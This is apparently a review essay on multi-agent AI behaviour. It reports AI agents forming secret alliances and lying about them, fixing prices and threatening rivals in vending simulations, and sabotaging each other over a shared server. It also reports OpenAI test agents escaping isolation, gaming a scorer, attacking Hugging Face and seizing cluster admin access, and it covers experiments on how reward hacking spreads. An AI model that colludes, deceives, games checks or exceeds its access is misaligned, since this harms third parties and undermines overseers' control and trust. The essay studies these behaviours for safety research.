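Agents with equal power can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in the GovSim fishery propose laws as short computer programs. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the community and showed the agents its effects before they voted. If a majority approved, the law took effect automatically from that round on. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel members.

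Each agent needed seven units of fish per round. It could cover a shortfall from savings, but an agent that ran out of savings left the game permanently. Rehm tested eight recent models in three lakes, with 40 runs for each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents had expelled someone.

| Lake | Final sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
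|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking further | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws appeared to help in the stable lake, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The laws made little difference where fish were scarce. In the third lake, the community had to build up savings early or reduce its numbers, and it usually did neither in time.

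Of the laws the agents proposed, 17% had a preview that named an agent to be expelled. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. To find out why, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when its expulsion would take effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when it would expel an agent immediately and the preview named that agent. They approved it 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of their explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so they hadn't missed what the law did.

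Under severe scarcity, 91% of agents voted to accept their own expulsion when one added sentence reminded them of their duty to the community, but only 2.5% did when the sentence advised them to act in their own interest. When the community began with 100 units in a treasury, its success rate in the third lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents had to pass laws to share the money, because the simulation never distributed it automatically.

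A group with a strong tendency to preserve itself would presumably shed members or build up reserves before the lake failed. Most of these groups did not, even though their members had proposed laws that could have saved them. The willingness to sacrifice a member also depended on the wording of the ballot, so it is hard to treat as a lasting tendency of the group. The fixed need of seven units makes it possible to apply the surplus test, which few experiments allow, but an agent that catches more than seven may be saving for a bad round.

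### Joining a secret alliance

Exclusion by a coalition appears most clearly in an experiment where researchers offered agents the means to form one. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) used two four-player games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river and eventually stops the apples from growing, so someone has to stop harvesting to clean it. An agent can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. Liar's Bar is a card game about bluffing.

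The researchers offered an agent either a private message channel or a supply of strategic hints to share with a partner of its choice. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the alliance formed only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when a neutral description didn't mention that the tools were unfair, they accepted between 49% and 100% of offers, depending on the model and tool. An alliance also required the chosen partner to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, so only 3% of its attempts produced an alliance.

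The instruction to win partly explains the near-universal acceptance of hints. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100% to 14%, although all the smaller open-weight models behaved as before. Raising ethical concerns in the offer reduced acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models. The high acceptance therefore also depended partly on the wording of the original offer, which disclosed the unfairness but did not discourage it.

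To see the alliances' effects, the researchers ran both games with four small open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Cleanup, equality, measured as in Perolat and colleagues' apple game, was 0.94 without a secret tool, 0.79 with the hints and 0.67 with the message channel. Agents outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others, and their scores levelled off while the allies' scores kept rising.

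This is coordinated exclusion, and it passes a version of the benchmark test because the allies gained more at the others' expense than players without the tools did. The message channel provides better evidence than the hints, which in the card game directly told allies not to challenge each other. But the researchers supplied both the idea of an alliance and the means to run it. They didn't replace an ally or force one to defect, so it is unclear whether members would enforce the arrangement or a newcomer would adopt it.

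Newer models also accepted the tools, at least in the card game. When the description was neutral and didn't mention an observer, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 took the private channel every time. When the channel was described as unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 0% and Claude Opus 5 100%.

Zeng and Rudzicz then asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases the agent denied it, almost always when the observer could see its public statement but not the record of its decision. The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but not open ones, as they might if they were protecting an alliance. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting tools that were openly available to every player, so its denials are poor evidence that it was protecting a partner.

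## Long simulations of businesses, marketplaces and shared workplaces

Zeng and Rudzicz gave their agents a secret tool and the idea of an alliance. Other researchers give each agent a long job, such as running a shop or rewriting a program, and ordinary tools such as email, then let it decide how to treat the other agents. If the agents form a cartel or truce, they do so without the researchers suggesting it. But so much happens in each run that it is hard to separate the causes of the agents' behavior.

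### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. An agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and answering customers. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent's score is its final bank balance.

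In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AIs, but they all go by human names, which hides which model runs which machine. Each agent's goal is to make more money than the others. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests of Claude models, quotes instructions from one round that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

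Misconduct doesn't affect the score. Agents can complain to management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in one round every complaint got only the same automatic reply. Andon Labs looks for misconduct in the agents' messages and written reasoning, but what it counts varies. It published the number of runs with a cartel for one model and the number of truces broken for another. These figures can't be compared directly, and none of them measures how far prices rose above a competitive benchmark.

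### Who proposes a price floor and who breaks it

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, adds that it organised the cartel itself and recruited all three competitors. Andon Labs later reported cartels involving Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview as well. The next three Claude models faced different rivals:

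| Claude model | Rivals | Final balance | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Behind both | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Behind both | Proposed every cartel |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Second | Proposed or joined cartels and broke 11 truces |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes price-fixing and agreements to divide the market. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival could report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

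Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they left the agreed price. It told one rival that Opus 4.8 and a third seller had far deeper reserves, so the rival would run out of money first, and asked it to restore its prices. None of the small models in Tran and Yu's trading experiment sent a threat. But threats are weaker evidence than actual retaliation, and Andon Labs didn't force an agent to cut its price, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.8 would have fought the price war or whether a rival would have lost money by cheating.

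Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the five Arena runs with Fable 5, only Fable 5 proposed collusion, and that Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations but GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in an earlier round, though, so it may not always refuse.

Five runs are very few, but Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Email volume can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus 4.8 relative to its total email.

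In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol tried a different tactic. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14.

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent price cut can greatly increase a seller's profit. Suppose 90 customers each buy the cheapest drink. If three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 drinks at a margin of 65 cents and earns $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 at a margin of 64 cents and earns $57.60, provided it has enough stock. An agent that proposes a price floor may therefore be trying to keep its rivals' prices up while it takes their customers.

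Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These totals suggest that many agreements were short-lived, but they don't establish which agent was least reliable, since an agent that joins more truces has more to break. An arrangement whose members keep cheating can pass the benchmark test for a while, but it does badly on the holding test.

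Colluding didn't reliably help agents earn more, either. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its round and came last. In July, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Opus 5 had averaged about $11,200 over five runs of the single-player version, so competition seems to have reduced its total considerably despite its agreements.

### Turning a rival into a customer

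Some Claude models also tried to gain control over a competitor by supplying it. Andon Labs found that earlier models had used their role as supplier to dictate a rival's prices. Fable 5 planned to make one competitor a wholesale customer and wrote about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

An agent that supplies a rival can limit how far the rival cuts its prices. A seller that buys drinks for $1.50 a bottle can charge $1.60 and still make money. If it comes to depend on a competitor that charges it $1.90, it can't sell below $1.90 without losing money. If the competitor pays $1.50 itself, it also earns 40 cents on every bottle it supplies.

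This is a fairly pure case of resource acquisition, because nobody told the agents to seek control over supply. They were told to make money, and control was a means to that end, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts for a single agent. But it is poor evidence of a collective drive, because the agent sought power over another member of the group for its own gain.

### The training behind the conduct

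Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on dealing with adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which then showed none of the same misconduct in Vending-Bench.

The change made the model worse at dealing with suppliers. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic wrote in May that it was working on training to improve the model's business ability while keeping its behaviour ethical.

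The explanation is more convincing for lying than for cartels. The system card names dishonesty but not price-fixing, and it discusses the single-player simulation, where there are no rival sellers to collude with. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. It was also a weaker competitor in general. It left its machine mostly empty, charged much more for Coke than its rivals did, and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. A model that runs its business badly may form fewer cartels because it deals with its rivals less effectively. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one part of the training.

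Even so, the evidence suggests that the misconduct comes more from the individual models than from the group. Fewer cartels formed after Anthropic changed the training, although the simulation's rules favoured them as much as before. Some of the misconduct, such as inventing a rival quote to get a discount from a supplier, requires no other seller. In the runs with Fable 5, the three agents shared a market and a goal, but one proposed cartels, one accepted and one refused.

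A cartel needs at least two willing members, so whether one forms depends on the mix of models. Fable 5's proposals led to cartels because Opus 4.8 accepted them. A market with Fable 5 and two copies of GPT-5.5 might have had no cartels, however many Fable 5 proposed. Lee found a similar pattern with price leaders and followers in a simpler market. To pass the survival test, a cartel would have to outlast the replacement of the agent that proposed it. Replacing Fable 5 partway through a year, while keeping the other agents' memories intact, would be a simple way to check this.

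### Agents that suspect a simulation

Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, and this affected whether it colluded. It sometimes colluded because it thought the rules allowed it, and sometimes declined because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had objected on grounds of ethics and integrity.

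Fable 5 was less consistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but then proposed price floors and dividing products between sellers.

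Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an action, since collusion and mild deception are harder to spot than outright fraud. It cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. The model might also treat hard bargaining and price deals, but not fraud, as normal moves in a business game.

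This makes it hard to predict what the same models would do in a real business. An agent may collude more if it thinks nobody can be harmed, or less if it suspects its ethics are being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated test sessions from real ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the model could distinguish real records from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

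Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, and its behaviour changed only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring about tests in general, but the experiment did not study cartels. The researchers found that Opus 4.8 had more trouble recognising tests that continued from records of real work, so a simulated company built on a real company's emails and accounts might elicit more representative behaviour than an invented one.

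### Many agents in one codebase

In shared software projects, by contrast, agents have a common task and no reason to compete. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions and access to a shared forum. Anthropic compared them with separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

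The group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. The separate agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories where the separate agents had been told to look. Within those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, partly because the group could choose where to search.

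The 45 agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them specialities. This was self-organisation, but Anthropic had given them the forum and told them to review each other's findings, and the flaws they collected were what it had asked for. Their division of labour may have made them better at this task, but it does not show that the group had a goal of its own.

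Groups did worse when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game in a shared codebase. It told some groups only to form teams, assigned teams in others, and put one agent in charge in the rest. The arrangement made little difference, and all the games were bad. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 sets of changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes merged, mainly by working on different files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of theirs merged while working on the same files.

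In an early version of this experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. The agents were copies of one model that had started at the same time on the same task, which could explain the match without any agreement between them. Anthropic saw similar matches in a writing workshop, where several agents chose the same title for their first story with no guidance on the subject. Apparent coordination among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are acting as a group, unless their messages show how they arranged it.

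Another Anthropic experiment tested whether groups of four agents could pool what their members knew. Each group chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A group that can't pool its members' knowledge would struggle to pursue any aim that depends on it.

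### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents in a shared workplace have goals that can't all be met. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other. They stopped one another's programs, disguised their own and took away each other's access to the server. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

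- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. The more capable models could still be aggressive, and in some runs a Mythos agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making a truce.

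The agents fought over a resource, the server, because each needed control of it to finish its job. Their instructions created the conflict, but how it ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. As with the vending machines, this suggests that the agents' individual dispositions explain much of the group's behaviour. All three agents in a run were copies of the same model, so the experiment can't show whether one aggressive agent would be enough to prevent a truce among more cooperative ones.

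In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents instead settled the matter with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two handed over the codebase.

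The losing agents put an agreement with their peers ahead of their users' instructions. This is the closest any result in these simulations comes to a group overriding its members' individual instructions. But the agents used the agreement to end a dispute over one server, not to acquire anything more.

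## The July 2026 case of OpenAI agents that organised themselves

The agents in Anthropic's experiments could affect each other because researchers had given them a shared server or forum. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, divided up work and attacked another company. This was not a planned experiment, so it had no control group, but the agents left a long record of their messages and reasoning.

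OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a text string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, some of which could run for days.

OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents failed. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its systems. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert led to the discovery of the agents' activity on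 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

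OpenAI found most of these transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. The transcripts cover nearly all of the board's activity but contain little information about agents that never used it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% took part. An agent that decided its task was impossible and stopped would probably not be in the data.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The reading agents often took the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them, though they didn't notice it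 doing so. About 7% of the transcripts contain short passages that agents had falsified, apparently as tests. The messages quoted below are therefore better evidence than the percentages.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the group's main coordinator.

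The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other agents took over parts of the work. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to the coordinator.

The OpenAI agents were closer to a loosely coupled system with a few influential members than to a team with one controller. Agents other than those at the top gave about nine in ten assignments and led the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy", which overstates how much control the agents at the top had.

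The agents also developed rules for shared work. An "owner" was responsible for a piece of work, a "hold" was a request to wait, and a "veto" was an instruction not to go ahead. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy, but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It checked how an agent had handled a similar problem and announced a countdown. When it received no veto, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

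The rules often worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then took their silence as consent. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent whose programs kept blocking a shared queue after others had asked it to pause. These rules are some evidence for the holding test, because agents did restrain themselves to help the group's work. But the evidence of enforcement is weak, since an agent could apparently ignore a hold with little consequence.

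Some of the apparent coordination came from agents having the same idea separately. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second agent seems not to have known about the first mailbox, which never received a message. Later that day, another agent saw a mailbox and explicitly copied the idea. Anthropic's agents had also chosen the same name for their branches without consulting each other. A shared habit is better evidence that agents are acting as a group when the record shows one agent learning it from another, as with the later mailbox.

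### Agents that risked their own task

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain flags without solving their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days trying to understand and fool this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

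To get some of the information they wanted, an agent had to risk its own run or would get the result too late to use it. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments. One volunteer tried something that could crash its run and never reported back. The others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Later experiments revealed something about how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved this alone.

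Many volunteers had little to lose. Agents that had seen their flag by illegitimate means called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, another argued that the first was poisoned anyway and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent decided to keep its promise, but the investigators did not confirm that it did. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance of success. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

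If an agent expects to fail, even a slight preference for helping others is enough to make it volunteer. These cases are therefore evidence that the agents were willing to help each other, but not that they valued the group above their own success. Agent 49903, which had more to lose, was the first to propose one of these experiments, and several others tried it. When its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10% and saw little to gain, so it cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

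### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face. Each of the 100 could have several reasons. All of them joined in the hour when participation grew fastest.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
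| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main reason was to learn how the scorer worked, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. Either could help an agent pass its own task. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and information about the scorer would have been useful to everyone.

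Elsewhere on the board, agents were more generous than the table suggests. They usually shared discoveries even when this did not clearly help their own task, and they rarely asked for something in return. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. They often recognised that it was outside their task. One acknowledged this but decided to continue, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw the attack and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its access to them.

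The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. But the group could also help an agent overcome its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

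### Whether a collective drive appeared

There is a serious case that the group had developed a drive of its own. Agents risked their own tasks for the group, recruited others to do the same, and maintained shared tools. Many sought access to Hugging Face without knowing clearly how it would help them, hoping to find something they could share. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own task. One noted that it had started with an assigned challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

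The work also continued as members came and went, with the first agent passing its notes to a successor. Agents in earlier training and test runs had used another message board. OpenAI erased it on 6 July without its incident leaders understanding what it was, and new agents had created a replacement by 8 July.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that many near-identical agents had the same problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI found that those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and a general way to cheat would work for every agent in that position. Each agent could therefore gain from pooling information even if it was pursuing only a higher score for itself.

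Training might explain why agents that expected to fail still helped others, which a shared problem doesn't explain. OpenAI trains its models in some settings to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them. It believes the unauthorised communication began when models carried this habit over to settings where they were supposed to work alone. Serious cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and training reinforced the behaviour. The replacement board is therefore weak evidence for the survival test, because the new agents could each have brought the habit with them in their weights, with nothing passing from the old group to the new one.

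In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Because this tendency depends so heavily on each agent's setup, it is hard to attribute to the group.

The end of the attack also suggests that the agents wanted access mainly to get a passing score. The coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when the attack had produced little that would help the agents pass the test. But a large share of the agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same moment that night, probably because something outside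 their control ended them. The effect of losing these agents on activity can't be separated from the effect of the poor results.

Some agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. The independent investigation did not cover this period. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that such groups will tend to drift towards more ambitious goals, but acknowledges that this one stayed focused on getting answers for its evaluation.

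The surplus test can be applied in this case, as in few others, because each task ended with a single flag. The agents kept gathering access for days after they could obtain their flags, but by their own mistaken account of the scoring they still needed a way to pass a second check, so this access was not clearly a surplus. The credentials and access that they collected without a clear plan come closest to a true surplus. Finding out whether these were a surplus would have required telling the agents that they had passed and seeing whether they kept collecting.

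It is also unclear how much the board changed the agents that used it. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been easy to persuade.

### Experiments on how cheating spreads

In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that another group of OpenAI agents had used a public wiki to share answers to a timed test. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found that simple models in which agents copy what they can see reproduced most of the group's collective structure.

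Controlled experiments can distinguish what agents learn from each other and what they would have done anyway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with six main models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Vaid fixed the hypotheses and sample sizes in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

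In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The rates below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, first round | 33% |
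| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The agents in the second row cheated before they had seen anyone else do so. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence. The first cheats therefore came from what agents were told about the scoring, not from teammates' influence.

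The jump from 4% to 94% overstates the effect of a teammate's cheat, because teams where a cheat appeared may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time when it saw no accepted cheats and 96% of the time when it saw one. One accepted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

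Agents seem to copy a cheat both because it appears to be allowed and because it shows them how to pass. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying of the same code from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied it. Telling agents that the cheat came from a teammate made a smaller difference. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Much of what looks like peer pressure could therefore be a response to a method that works. The code itself also mattered, since 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that an agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

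Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nobody's code was labelled accepted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The planted cheat did not spread on the other problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

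The habit persisted within a conversation but barely passed to a new agent. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Cheating also helped each agent's own result, so Vaid's agents did not have to give anything up for their teammates. The experiments can therefore help explain why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but not why some risked their own tasks.

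Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been accepted. When agents had an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had been accepted.

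## Whether arguments about power-seeking apply to a group with no single goal

Some of the OpenAI agents collected credentials and access without a clear plan for using them. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour from a single capable agent, because access is useful for almost any goal. Its prediction for a group whose members have different goals is less clear.

### The argument for one agent

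Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable goal-seeking systems would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as resources and survival, because these improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". For example, more computers would help even an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π.

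*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures the power of a position as the best result an agent could get from there under each possible reward function, averaged over those functions.

Suppose an agent can go left into a room with one exit or right into a room with three. Each exit leads to a different final outcome with its own random reward between 0 and 1, and nothing else is rewarded. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best policy goes right three times in four. The agent also has more power in the right-hand room, since the best of three random rewards averages 0.75 and a single one averages 0.5. If the left-hand outcome is shutdown, three-quarters of agents with rewards drawn this way do better by avoiding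 it.

The result doesn't depend on this way of drawing rewards. Any four different rewards can be arranged across the outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. In general, if one choice offers all the options of another under different labels, plus some extra ones, it is optimal for most arrangements of the rewards.

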